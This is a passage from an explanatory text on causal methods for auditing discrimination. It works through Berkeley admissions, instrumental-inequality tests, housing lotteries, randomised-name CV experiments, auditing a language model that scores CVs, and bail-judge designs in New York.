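| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Half the men but only 7 per cent of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. To remove the effect of this difference, Freedman and colleagues average the departments' admission rates, giving each department the same weight for both sexes. The averages are 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Nearly all of this 4-point advantage for women comes from department A.

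(The departmental counts are widely used in teaching, but they do not appear in the 1975 paper. The documentation of *UCB_applicants*, a version of the dataset with one row per applicant, describes their origin as unclear.)

### Kruskal's objection

Bickel and his colleagues compared the departments to a fishnet with two sizes of mesh. The female fish all swim at the small mesh and the male fish at the large one, so only males get through. In the passage, which Zeitler quotes in *Causality, AI and Ethics*, the fish are "all of identical size". The statistician William Kruskal objected to this kind of assumption in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. If some hidden characteristic affects both where people apply and whether they get in, men and women who apply to the same department may not be comparable. Kruskal's example was the applicant's state of residence.

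Skills could have the same effect. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to two departments, engineering and history. Half of each sex are better at maths and the other half at writing. The men choose a department by tossing a coin, while every woman chooses the one that suits her strength. Engineering admits 80 per cent of men who are better at maths and 40 per cent of other men. It lowers every woman's chance by 20 percentage points, so it admits 60 per cent of women who are better at maths. History admits applicants at the same rates, but favours those who are better at writing.

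| Applicants to engineering | Number | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Men, better at maths | 50 | 40 |
| Men, better at writing | 50 | 20 |
| Women, better at maths | 100 | 60 |

Engineering and history each admit 60 of their 100 male applicants and 60 of their 100 female applicants. Comparing men and women within each department therefore shows equal admission rates, although both departments discriminate against every woman who applies. If they stopped, they would admit 80 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, and the same comparison would suggest discrimination against men.

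In the whole population, strength in maths is unrelated to sex. Among people who applied to engineering, however, the women are better at maths than the men, because only the women used their strengths to choose. The auditor creates this correlation by comparing people within a department. Adding income as a covariate to split the effect of neighbourhood on credit scores into two parts caused the same problem.

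The 108 women who applied to Berkeley's department A may have been unusually strong candidates. If so, their admission rate of 82 per cent, against 62 per cent for men, could be compatible with equal treatment, or even with discrimination against women.

### A test that allows for hidden causes

Bhadane and colleagues reanalyse the Berkeley data without assuming that Kruskal was wrong. In their model, a hidden cause $U$ can affect both the department $D$ and the decision $R$, which is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. With $A$ for the applicant's sex, and $N_D$ and $N_R$ for all other influences, the structural equations are

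$$D = f_D(A, U, N_D), \qquad R = f_R(A, D, U, N_R).$$

The functions can take any form, but the model assumes that $U$, $N_D$ and $N_R$ are unrelated to sex and that nothing has distorted who appears in the data.

The paper considers three causal definitions of fairness:

- **Graphical:** there is no arrow from sex to the decision, so $A$ drops out of $f_R$.
- **Counterfactual:** for any department, an applicant would get the same decision there if their sex were different.
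- **Interventional:** if everyone applied to a given department, it would admit the same share of them whether they were all men or all women.

The graphical and counterfactual definitions are equivalent, but the interventional one is weaker. Suppose a department tosses a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. Each result depends on the applicant's sex, but men and women have the same 50 per cent chance of admission, so the department meets only the interventional definition.

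Records of sex, department and decision can't reveal this difference. Bhadane and colleagues prove that all three definitions are compatible with exactly the same records, namely those that satisfy Pearl's instrumental inequality. For every department $d$,

$$\sum_{r} \max_{a} \Pr(D = d, R = r \mid A = a) \le 1.$$

If the inequality fails, the process is unfair by all three definitions, provided the model is right. If it holds, some process without any direct effect could have produced the same records. The paper proves this for two sexes, two possible decisions and any finite number of departments.

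Other definitions of fairness lead to different tests. One common approach estimates the average direct effect over departments, which can be zero even when one department favours men and another favours women. At least with two departments, this test is weaker than the instrumental inequality. Counterfactual fairness in its original form is much stricter. In this model it requires equal overall admission rates, so Berkeley's 10-point gap would count as unfair even if it came entirely from where people chose to apply.

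To apply the inequality to a finite sample, Bhadane and colleagues use a Bayesian test on the 4,526 applicants to the six largest departments. There are 24 combinations of sex, department and decision. The test has three steps:

1. Start by treating every possible set of probabilities for the 24 combinations as equally likely.
2. Update these beliefs with the observed counts.
3. Draw a million sets of probabilities from the updated beliefs and count how many violate the inequality.

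None of them violated the inequality, so the probability that it holds is above 99.999 per cent. The paper concludes that fairness is "undecidable" from these data, because both a fair and an unfair process could have produced them. Bickel and his colleagues had concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination.

But the data would have passed this test whatever the admissions committees had done. For each department, the sum in the inequality can be no larger than the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who applied there. This total is highest for department C, which attracted 12 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women. Even if C had admitted every man and rejected every woman who applied there, the sum would have been 44 per cent, well below the limit of 100 per cent.

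If all six departments had done this, the records would still fit a process with no direct effect. Every applicant would have to be someone who would choose a department that would admit them if they were a man, and one that would reject them if they were a woman. Nobody would believe this, but the model can't rule it out because it allows a hidden cause of any strength.

Bhadane and colleagues' check on their starting beliefs also shows how little the decisions affect the result. They tried other starting beliefs, including some that heavily favour equal probabilities for all 24 combinations. The result was the same even with the most extreme of these, which outweighs the data from real applicants by about 500 to 1.

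### How large could the direct effect be?

An auditor can calculate how large a direct effect could be, as well as test whether one exists. The controlled direct effect for a department is the difference between the admission rate if everyone applied there as a woman and the rate if everyone applied there as a man. *Improved estimation of controlled direct effects in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2005) used a computer to search for the smallest and largest values of this effect that given data allow. Cai, Kuroki and colleagues then derived general formulas for these limits in *Bounds on Direct Effect in the Presence of Confounded Intermediate Variables* (2008).

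The counts for department A come from the dataset described in R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*. Of the 1,835 women in the dataset, department A admitted 89 and rejected 19. Of the 2,691 men, it admitted 512 and rejected 313.

Because sex is unrelated to the hidden causes, the women are representative of all applicants in those respects. About 4.9 per cent of the women applied to A and got in, so if everyone applied there as a woman, A would admit at least 4.9 per cent. Another 1.0 per cent applied and failed, so it would admit at most 99.0 per cent. The records contain no information about how A would have treated the other 94 per cent of women. The same reasoning for men gives a rate between 19.0 and 88.4 per cent. The direct effect of being a woman is therefore at least

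$$\frac{89}{1835} - \left(1 - \frac{313}{2691}\right) \approx -0.84$$

and at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{19}{1835}\right) - \frac{512}{2691} \approx 0.80.$$

Being a woman might lower an applicant's chance of getting into department A by 84 percentage points or raise it by 80. The other departments' ranges are about as wide:

| Department | Share of men who applied there | Share of women who applied there | Possible direct effect of being a woman |
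|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 6% | −0.84 to 0.80 |
| B | 21% | 1% | −0.91 to 0.86 |
| C | 12% | 32% | −0.81 to 0.74 |
| D | 15% | 20% | −0.82 to 0.82 |
| E | 7% | 21% | −0.90 to 0.82 |
| F | 14% | 19% | −0.86 to 0.82 |

Without any data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. In each row, the data narrow this range by the sum of the two shares. Splitting a university into more departments makes each share smaller, so the ranges get wider.

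The instrumental inequality holds for a department exactly when that department's range includes zero. Bhadane and colleagues point out this connection, which Cai and colleagues had not mentioned. Cai and colleagues also derive narrower bounds for cases where the auditor can assume that certain effects never run in the wrong direction. These assumptions are hard to apply to a choice among six departments with no natural order.

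### Distinctions for doctoral students

Unlike the gap in the Berkeley data, the gap in the second dataset that Bhadane and colleagues examine does not disappear within departments. In *Gender inequality in cum laude distinctions for PhD students*, Bol (2023) studied 5,239 people who received doctorates from a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. The university awarded a distinction to 6.57 per cent of the men and 3.68 per cent of the women, a ratio of about 1.8. The gap appeared in all six academic fields and was just as large among students of the same doctoral advisor.

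If no hidden cause affects both a student's field and the award, these figures imply a direct effect of sex. Bhadane and colleagues then allowed for such a cause and reran their Bayesian test. It found no violations in a million draws, so they again concluded that fairness is undecidable.

This test could not realistically have found a violation either. Distinctions are so rare that the sum in the inequality could exceed 1 only if a single field contained more than 93 per cent of either the men or the women.

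The hidden-cause explanation is also less plausible here than at Berkeley. If sex shares no causes with the award, the overall gap between men and women is the total effect of sex. Without a direct effect, the whole gap would have to come from women's choice of field. But Bol found that distinctions were, if anything, more common in fields with more women. So women would have to be choosing fields where other people often earned distinctions but which didn't suit their own talents.

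Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, offer a way to measure how strong such a hidden cause would have to be. They consider bounds that allow hidden causes of any strength often too wide to be useful. Their method describes the hidden cause by two ratios. In the doctoral example, suppose the hidden cause is a particular talent. The first ratio, $r_1$, is how many times as common the talent is among men as among women in the same field. The second, $r_2$, is how many times it multiplies a man's chance of a distinction within his field. (Both are the largest values across fields.) The hidden cause can then inflate the apparent direct effect by a factor of at most

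$$\frac{r_1 r_2}{r_1 + r_2 - 1}.$$

With both ratios at 2, this factor is 1.33. It would reduce an apparent effect of 1.8 to no less than 1.35, so men would still be at least 35 per cent more likely to get a distinction for reasons other than their field. To explain the whole gap, both ratios must exceed 1.8 and at least one must be 3 or more. The talent is equally common among men and women overall, so any imbalance within fields would have to come entirely from how people choose their fields. According to Ding and VanderWeele, a correlation that arises in this way is usually weaker than the influences that produce it.

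The three-variable test also leaves out evidence about the committees that judge dissertations. Among students with the same advisor, all-male committees gave distinctions to 9.1 per cent of men and 3.3 per cent of women. When at least a quarter of the committee were women, the gap disappeared. The choice of field seems unlikely to cause this pattern. But advisors help to choose the committees, so they aren't randomly assigned, and Bol does not go as far as calling the gap bias. Men might, for example, be overrepresented among the very best dissertations, though Bol finds little support for this in earlier research.

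### What a violation would prove

The inequality can detect discrimination when most people of both sexes have the same value of the intermediate variable. Suppose 90 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women apply to one programme, which admits 70 per cent of its male applicants and 20 per cent of its female applicants. Then 63 per cent of men apply there and are admitted, while 72 per cent of women apply there and are rejected. The two add up to 135 per cent, which violates the inequality.

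With those application shares, the test detects any gap larger than about 11 percentage points. If the shares were 60 per cent, it would detect only gaps larger than 67 points, and if they were 50 per cent or less, it could not detect any gap.

An auditor of loans faces a similar limit, with race in place of sex and neighbourhood in place of department. A detailed classification of neighbourhoods would leave too few people in each one. Two broad categories would make the shares larger, but differences within each category could then produce a violation without any direct effect, as with the housing lottery.

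A genuine violation would also not prove that the decision-maker had looked at anyone's sex or race, because a direct effect includes every route except the one through the intermediate variable. For example, if the intermediate variable is neighbourhood and belonging to a racial group also lowers credit scores by lowering pay, a lender who sees only credit scores produces a direct effect of race without knowing any applicant's race. Whether such an effect is unfair is a separate moral question.

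Selection can produce a violation too. RDocumentation's *ucberk* page reports that Berkeley received about 15,000 applications for that autumn. It also reports that some applicants withdrew or moved to another term, and that only 12,763 of the remaining applications were complete enough for a decision. Many other people must have considered graduate study and never applied. If discouragement kept all but the strongest women from applying, sex and ability would be correlated among the applicants even if they were unrelated in the population. Bhadane and colleagues leave selection out of their model, but argue that including it would not change their verdict on Berkeley, because it only adds ways for a fair process to produce the same records. For the same reason, selection would weaken the case for discrimination if an auditor did find a violation.

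Independence is doubtful for race even without selection, because parents pass on both race and wealth to their children. Family background can therefore affect a loan decision in ways unrelated to how the lender treats race.

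## Which instruments exist for addresses and names?

Housing lotteries are the best instruments for addresses, because they change where people live and select winners at random. Nothing comparable exists for people's own names. Researchers can randomise the name on a job application, but this measures how employers react to the name, not whether having that name has affected the applicant's education or work history.

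### Moving to Opportunity

The lottery in the running example has a real counterpart in Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran in five large cities in the 1990s. The department invited families from public housing in very poor areas to apply, and a lottery assigned them to three groups. The first group got help finding a flat and a rent voucher that was valid only in areas with a poverty rate below 10 per cent. The second got an ordinary voucher without this restriction. The third got no voucher and could stay in public housing.

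*Do Neighborhoods Affect the Credit Market Decisions of Low-Income Borrowers?* (Miller and Soo, 2021) used this lottery to study participants' credit and found higher credit scores and more use of credit among people who had to move to the lowest-poverty areas as young children.

This is close to what the auditor of a lender wants to know, but the age at the move matters. A loan application gives the address where an adult lives now. Suppose each childhood year spent one step higher on the disadvantage index lowers an adult's score by 1 point, and the adult's own address has no effect. Someone who spent ten childhood years at disadvantage 8 then loses 50 points compared with someone who spent them at disadvantage 3. If the first person now lives at 3 and the second has just moved to 8, a lender who adds 10 points per step of present disadvantage gives the extra 50 points to the second person,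 though it was the first whose score was lowered. To correct for the childhood neighbourhood, the lender would have to ask where applicants grew up.

The first stage was substantial but far from complete. About half of the families offered a restricted voucher used it, compared with about three in five of those offered an ordinary one. Suppose the children in the restricted group later score 6 points higher on average than children whose families got no voucher. If only the half who moved benefited, moving raised their scores by an average of 12 points. This figure would apply to families who lived in public housing, volunteered for the experiment and found a landlord willing to take the voucher, and most loan applicants are not like these families.

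### Routes other than the neighbourhood

In the running example, the most worrying violation of exclusion was that the prize also paid part of the rent. This is less of a problem in Moving to Opportunity, because public housing is also subsidised. Tenants in public housing and those with vouchers usually pay about 30 per cent of their income in rent, so a family that moves with a voucher may pay much the same as before. The problem remains for families who would have left public housing anyway, since without a voucher they would have paid the market rent.

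Other routes are harder to rule out. Private tenants often pay their own gas and electricity bills, and an unpaid bill can end up with a debt collector and on a credit record. Moving also disrupts schooling and separates people from neighbours who might have lent them money or looked after their children. Someone who had always lived in the better area would not experience these effects of moving.

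Having two kinds of voucher helps to separate these effects, because both involve leaving public housing for a private flat but they lead to different neighbourhoods. Let $\gamma$ be the effect on credit scores of moving with a voucher, apart from any change of neighbourhood. Suppose that an offer of the restricted voucher gets half of the families to move and lowers the group's average disadvantage by 1 step. An offer of the ordinary voucher gets 60 per cent to move and lowers it by 0.6 steps. If the two groups score 12.5 and 9 points higher than families without vouchers, the separate instrumental estimates are −12.5 and −15. Taken together, the results give two equations,

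$$-\beta + 0.5\gamma = 12.5, \qquad -0.6\beta + 0.6\gamma = 9,$$

and the solution is $\beta = -10$ and $\gamma = 5$.

This assumes that $\gamma$ is the same for both groups of movers, which is doubtful because only the restricted group got help with the search. If that help raised the scores of those who moved by another 2 points, the restricted group would score 13.5 points higher than families without vouchers, and the equations would give −12 instead of −10.

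### Lines on old maps

A boundary design compares people on either side of a line that once affected how institutions treated the areas it separated. In the 1930s, a US federal agency called the Home Owners' Loan Corporation graded city neighbourhoods by how risky it considered lending there, and coloured those with the lowest grade red on its maps. If a low grade made an area poorer for decades, which side of the old line a house is on could serve as an instrument for neighbourhood disadvantage today.

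Such a design would cover many people who would never enter a housing lottery. But the agency had reasons to draw the lines where the housing and the residents already differed, so a researcher would need census records from before the maps to find stretches where the two sides were alike. Even there, today's residents have chosen which side to live on. People with poor credit may have moved to the cheaper side, in which case their credit affects where they live and independence fails.

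A researcher could avoid this by following the descendants of families who lived near the line in the 1930s, wherever they live now. But the exclusion assumption could then fail, because families on the red side who could not get a mortgage may have built up less wealth and left less to their grandchildren. If descendants from the red side live one step higher on the disadvantage index and score 14 points lower, and 4 of those points come from smaller inheritances, the instrumental estimate is −14 points per step when the true effect is −10. Since lost housing wealth is one of the main harms that people attribute to redlining, it would be odd to assume that smaller inheritances have no effect on scores.

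The researcher needs only the 14-point gap to estimate the total harm the maps did, because that total includes the lost inheritance. A housing lottery is a much more convincing instrument for estimating the effect of a present-day address.

### Randomised names

Bertrand and Mullainathan ran the best-known experiment on names, reported in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* In 2001 and 2002, they answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with almost 5,000 invented CVs. They usually sent each employer four, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one CV in each pair a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate by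 3.2 percentage points, as much as about eight more years of work experience did.

We can treat the name as an instrument, the employer's perception of the applicant's race as the variable it shifts, and the callback as the outcome. Independence holds because the names were assigned at random. The 3.2-point gap in callbacks is the reduced form. Because some employers will not recognise a name as Black, the gap understates the effect of perceived race on those who do.

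The first stage is the difference that the name makes to perceived race. Bertrand and Mullainathan asked 30 people in Chicago about each name, and dropped a few, such as Maurice and Jerome, that are distinctively Black in birth records but that many people did not recognise as such. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, ran a much larger survey, in which 7,881 people wrote down the race they associated with a series of names. When the surname matched, respondents perceived Black names as Black 82.5 per cent of the time and white names as white 92.4 per cent of the time. Write $q$ for the share of people who take a white name for a Black one, which is at most 7.6 per cent. The effect of perceived race is then

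$$\frac{3.2}{0.825 - q},$$

which is between 3.9 percentage points (if $q = 0$) and 4.3 (if $q = 0.076$).

This is only a rough calculation because it combines two different studies. Gaddis tested many names that were not in the original experiment, and his respondents were online workers he had asked to think about race. A recruiter skimming a pile of CVs may not notice the name. If one in five recruiters missed it, the first stage would be at most 66 per cent and the effect at least 4.8 points.

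The rescaled figure also measures a different effect from the original one. The original 3.2 points is the average loss for an applicant called Lakisha across all employers, including those who don't connect her name with race. The rescaled figure is higher because it covers only employers who do. Neither figure is the loss for a typical Black applicant. According to Gaddis, only 18.9 per cent of Black children born in New York State between 1994 and 2012 had a name given more commonly by Black than white mothers. Employers may not learn the race of the others until the interview.

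Rescaling is more useful for comparing experiments that used different names. Gaddis describes three audits of the value of for-profit college degrees, conducted at about the same time and in many of the same cities. One signalled race only through surnames, paired with generic or typically white first names, and found no racial discrimination. In Gaddis's own survey, 67.9 per cent of respondents still perceived white first names as white when a Black surname followed. If no more than 32.1 per cent perceive such a name as Black, a true effect of 4 points would appear as a gap of at most 1.3 points, which a small experiment could easily miss.

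### A decision is not a feature

These figures measure how a decision, like the lender's score $R$, responds to the name when the rest of the CV is held fixed, so none of them is a proxy effect in the sense of $\beta$. An auditor of software can measure the same response by submitting an application twice under different names.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also assigned postal addresses at random. Applicants with addresses in wealthier, more educated or whiter neighbourhoods got more callbacks. This shows that employers respond to an address on paper, but not whether living there would have improved the applicant's CV. A housing lottery can measure that kind of effect.

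To find out whether names affect features such as school grades, a researcher would need an instrument that changes the names parents give their children and has no other connection with the grades. The nearest substitute is to compare siblings, one with a distinctively Black name and one without, which holds constant whatever they share. But this is not a true instrument, because parents whose taste in names changes between births may also have changed jobs, partners or neighbourhoods.

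### What else a name conveys

The exclusion restriction in the CV experiment is that names affect callbacks only through perceived race. It would fail if employers also inferred social class from a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan gave two reasons to doubt that this explains their results. First, they found little relationship between the callback rate for each name and the typical education of mothers who choose it. Second, an address in a wealthy area did not help applicants with Black names any more than it helped those with white names. It should have helped them more if employers had been marking down Black names because they sounded poor.

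But birth records may be a poor guide to what employers think. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) asked 11,530 Americans in five surveys for their impressions of 1,000 names. Respondents thought that people with Black names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white names. In one survey, respondents also learned the person's degree. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class, although the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

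Whether this violates exclusion depends on how employers form their beliefs about class. An employer might infer from the name Lakisha that the applicant is Black, and therefore assume that she is poor. Perceived race then causes the belief about class, so this route is part of the effect the experiment aims to measure. Exclusion fails only if the name affects beliefs about class by a route other than perceived race. The average ratings in the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases, because the Black and white names differed in both perceived race and perceived class.

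Gaddis provides a better comparison. In New York birth records, about 92 per cent of boys called DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about the same share of boys called Jabari. But only 12.8 per cent of mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 56.8 per cent of those who chose Jabari. Suppose an employer knew this and was 5 percentage points more likely to call back an applicant whose mother had been to college. The callback rate for Jabari would then be 2.2 percentage points higher than for DaQuan, which is about two-thirds of the racial gap in the original experiment, even though the two names are equally strong evidence of race.

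Respondents recognised Black names 91.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of names most typical of less educated mothers, and 59.5 per cent of the time for the quarter most typical of more educated mothers, averaged over different kinds of surname. The names with the strongest first stage are therefore also the most likely to suggest low social class, which creates a dilemma for anyone designing an audit.

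Suppose that being perceived as Black costs an applicant 4 points, and that names typical of less educated mothers cost another point because of class. Suppose also that nobody takes the white names for Black ones. The results would be:

| Black names used | Callback gap | First stage | Estimated effect of perceived race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of less educated mothers | 4.7 points | 91.8% | 5.1 points |
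| Typical of more educated mothers | 2.4 points | 59.5% | 4.0 points |

One audit seems to have found twice as much discrimination as the other if we compare only their callback gaps. Most of this difference comes from the first stage, and rescaling removes that part. The remaining difference, between 5.1 and 4.0, comes from the violation of exclusion. A researcher with enough applications could use this comparison as an over-identification test, but few audits so far have collected the data for it. Gaddis found 89 audits that used names to signal race, and fewer than one in five had tested how people perceive the names.

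A sensitivity analysis is possible even without such a test. If $q$ is zero and class accounts for between 0 and 1 point of the 3.2-point gap, the effect of perceived race is between 2.7 and 3.9 points. To explain the whole gap, the class signal would have to reduce applicants' chances by 3.2 points, as much as eight years of experience would raise them.

### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe the general problem behind these disputes. Researchers often change one detail in a story, such as a person's name, to see how people respond to the attribute that it suggests. Let $Z$ be the wording, $D$ a reader's belief about the attribute, and $B$ their beliefs about background facts that the attribute does not influence in the real world. The wording is information equivalent if, for every reader $i$,

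$$B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0).$$

If this fails, the wording can affect the response through $B$ as well as through $D$, so the exclusion restriction fails too. Randomising the wording does not prevent this, because readers draw their conclusions after seeing it.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that failures are predictable. A reader who knows how attributes go together in the real world and updates rationally will revise their beliefs about anything that correlates with the new information. These inferences should therefore reintroduce the confounders of an ordinary observational study.

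To test this, Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. As a placebo test, they then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier in ten respects, including its region, main religion and trade with the United States. The two groups gave significantly different answers on all ten.

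They also tried three remedies. Telling readers that the story described a general situation, not a specific country, had little effect. Stating some of the background facts, such as the country's trade and alliances, reduced the differences in beliefs about those facts but left large differences about religion and oil reserves. The most effective remedy was to add a chance event to the story, in which a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president survives and the country stays democratic. Readers have little reason to think that a country whose president survived the shooting was richer or more Christian to begin with, and the differences became much smaller for most of the ten facts.

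A chance event in a story can also change readers' other beliefs. In another experiment, people who read that they had won a lottery for free childcare at work formed somewhat different beliefs about the firm from people who read that they had lost. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that losers may have assumed that the firm offered only a few places, and winners that it offered many. A real lottery avoids this problem because winners and losers face the same odds, whatever they believe.

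For names, the main available remedy is to state more facts about the person. Dafoe and colleagues repeated an experiment by DeSante in which Americans assessed a welfare applicant with a name such as Emily or Latoya. Adding a rating of the applicant's quality as a worker made beliefs about the two women more similar in most respects, including work experience and criminal record. But beliefs still differed by name about whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. Only 156 people read the basic version and 312 read the longer one, so smaller differences in other beliefs could have gone undetected.

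Race has no equivalent of the gunman because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, it is hard to imagine a process that assigns race at random and leaves a person's background unchanged. This also makes it unclear which beliefs a researcher should hold constant. A researcher who wants to isolate racial hostility would hold beliefs about poverty constant, but one who also objects to employers assuming that Black applicants are poor would not.

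If the proxy is the name itself and the auditor believes names should not affect hiring, then any callback gap between names is a problem, whether it comes from race or class. The auditor needs the exclusion restriction only to attribute the gap to race.

### Varying names in software

An auditor can run the same experiment on a language model that scores CVs, which is cheaper and more precise than writing to employers. The auditor can submit every CV under every name, so the CVs being compared differ only in the name, and can repeat each query to average out random variation in the scores.

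However, exclusion is no easier to defend. A language model learns from text in which names correlate with class, age, religion and nationality as well as race, and any of these associations could affect the score. An auditor can apply the placebo test by asking the model, in separate queries, what education or income it associates with each name. The answers are only suggestive, because a model's reply to a direct question may not reflect what influenced its score.

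It is more reliable to vary race and class separately. Suppose a model gives the same CV these average scores:

| Name on the CV | Score |
|---|---|
| White, typical of more educated mothers | 70 |
| Black, typical of more educated mothers | 68 |
| Black, typical of less educated mothers | 64 |

An audit that compared only the first name with the third would report a racial gap of 6 points. The middle row suggests that race accounts for 2 of those points and class for 4. This split is valid only if the names in the first two rows suggest the same class, which birth records alone cannot establish.

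### Using audit data to test hiring algorithms

Experiments with invented CVs can also provide data for evaluating an algorithm. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses data from an earlier experiment on age discrimination, in which researchers sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19 per cent of applicants aged about 30, and 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65.

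Sariola and colleagues trained two standard kinds of model, random forests and neural networks, to predict who would get a callback. A company that automates hiring using its own past decisions would do much the same. They measured fairness by the false positive rate, which is the share the model selects among applicants who should not get a callback. However, the employers' own discriminatory decisions determined who "should not" get one.

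They show with an example how much this can matter. Suppose employers turned down 100 applicants in each age group, and the model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 points. Another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because they were young, and the model selected 15 of them. Counting those 15 selections as errors raises the error rate for younger applicants to 45 out of 120, or 37.5 per cent. Employers rejected 20 of the 100 older applicants only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of these. Those selections were correct, so the error rate for older applicants falls to 5 out of 80, or 6.25 per cent. The true gap is about 31 points.

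In ordinary hiring data, nobody knows how many decisions to change, because one group might be better qualified. In the experiment, the researchers had given both groups comparable CVs, so the callback rates should have been equal. Sariola and colleagues used a random forest to estimate how much being younger raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed the decisions that age was most likely to have determined, in pairs of one younger and one older applicant, until the rates matched.

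They compared this repair with a common remedy, which deletes older applicants without callbacks from the training data until the groups have equal callback rates. For random forests, the results were:

| Training data | Decisions used for testing | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points in favour of younger applicants |
| Equalised by deletion | Original | 3.1 points in favour of older applicants |
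| Equalised by deletion | Repaired | 4.2 points in favour of younger applicants |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points in favour of younger applicants |

The second and third rows describe the same training method, but changing the test data reverses the conclusion. With a neural network, the gap in the third row was 9.5 points. The disagreement between the two tests grew when Sariola and colleagues resampled the data so that 90 per cent of younger applicants and 10 per cent of older ones spoke Spanish, which employers valued. A neural network trained on equalised data then favoured older applicants by 11 points when tested against the original decisions, and younger applicants by 27 points when tested against the repaired decisions.

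The evidence that the common remedy can look fair when it isn't seems stronger than the evidence that the repair works. The repaired decisions are estimates of what unbiased employers would have done, and a model trained on them has an advantage when the test data come from the same procedure. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with an AUC below 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

Age raises the same problem of information equivalence as names. A 65-year-old with the work history of a 30-year-old has decades unaccounted for, while a 65-year-old with a full history has more experience than the younger applicant. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that older applicants should have longer histories, but their repair treats the whole difference in callbacks as discrimination. If employers were partly reacting to the work history, equal callback rates would be the wrong target.

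## What have audits based on randomly assigned judges found?

In many American courts, a defendant's bail judge depends on little more than who is on shift, and some judges release far more people than others. Researchers can therefore use the judge as an instrument for pretrial release. An audit of bail decisions in New York City that used this method found that judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who posed the same risk.

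*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examined 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. Judges work shifts set by a rotating calendar, and most defendants appear soon after arrest, so neither defendants nor the police can easily pick a judge. The judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. Among cases from the same court and period, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

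### The gap to be measured

A bail judge's legal task is to release most people while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A defendant has misconduct potential if they would do either of these when released. Arnold and colleagues measure disparate impact, which they define as the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. Let $w_1$ and $b_1$ be the release rates of white and Black defendants who have this potential, $w_0$ and $b_0$ the rates for those who don't, and $\mu$ the share of all defendants who have it. Then

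$$\text{disparate impact} = (1-\mu)(w_0 - b_0) + \mu\,(w_1 - b_1).$$

This is different from the direct effect of race. Suppose a judge ignores race but relies on criminal records, and police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour. Black defendants will then have longer records than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, so the judge will release them less often. An experiment that changed only the defendant's race would show no effect on the judge's decisions.

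The measure doesn't estimate the causal effect of a proxy, which would be how a defendant's record or any other outcome would change if they lived somewhere else or had another name. It also treats misconduct potential as given, even if discrimination in housing or jobs has made some people more likely to miss court.

### Estimating risk among people in jail

Courts learn whether a defendant would engage in misconduct only if a judge releases them, because someone in jail can't miss a court date. Similarly, lenders see repayments only from people they lent money to. Among released defendants, misconduct was 6.6 percentage points more common for Black than for white defendants. Because judges chose whom to release, the gap among all defendants could be larger or smaller.

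The audit needs the average misconduct potential of each group, including people in jail. Arnold and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. For each judge and each race, compute the release rate and the share of released defendants who commit misconduct.
2. Fit a line or curve through these points, separately by race.
3. Extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent.

If a judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate among her defendants would estimate the rate for all defendants if released, because cases are assigned to judges almost at random. No judge releases everyone, but some come close, so auditors can extrapolate from the rates they observe. Suppose judges who release 70 per cent of defendants see misconduct from 26 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it from 36 per cent. A straight line through these points gives an estimate of 41 per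 cent at a release rate of 100 per cent.

In New York, the most flexible version of this method put average misconduct potential at 34.6 per cent for white defendants and 43.6 per cent for Black defendants. A linear extrapolation gave 33.8 and 40.0 per cent. These averages cover all defendants, whereas the usual instrumental estimate covers only compliers, here people whom some judges would release and others would detain. However, the averages depend on the shape assumed for the line beyond the most lenient judges. Arnold and colleagues tested the extrapolation by applying it to a risk score that they could compute for every defendant. The result agreed with the true average for Black defendants and narrowly missed it for white defendants.

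### The New York results

We can now see how the estimate works using the citywide averages. For every 1,000 defendants of each race, the figures are roughly:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, and committed misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Released, and did not | 563 | 464 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 346 | 436 |
| Would not | 654 | 564 |
| Release rate of those who would | 59.0% | 53.0% |
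| Release rate of those who would not | 86.1% | 82.3% |

The gaps in the last two rows are 6.0 and 3.8 points. About 39 per cent of all defendants have misconduct potential, so the weighted average gap is 4.7 points, out of a raw gap of 7.2 points.

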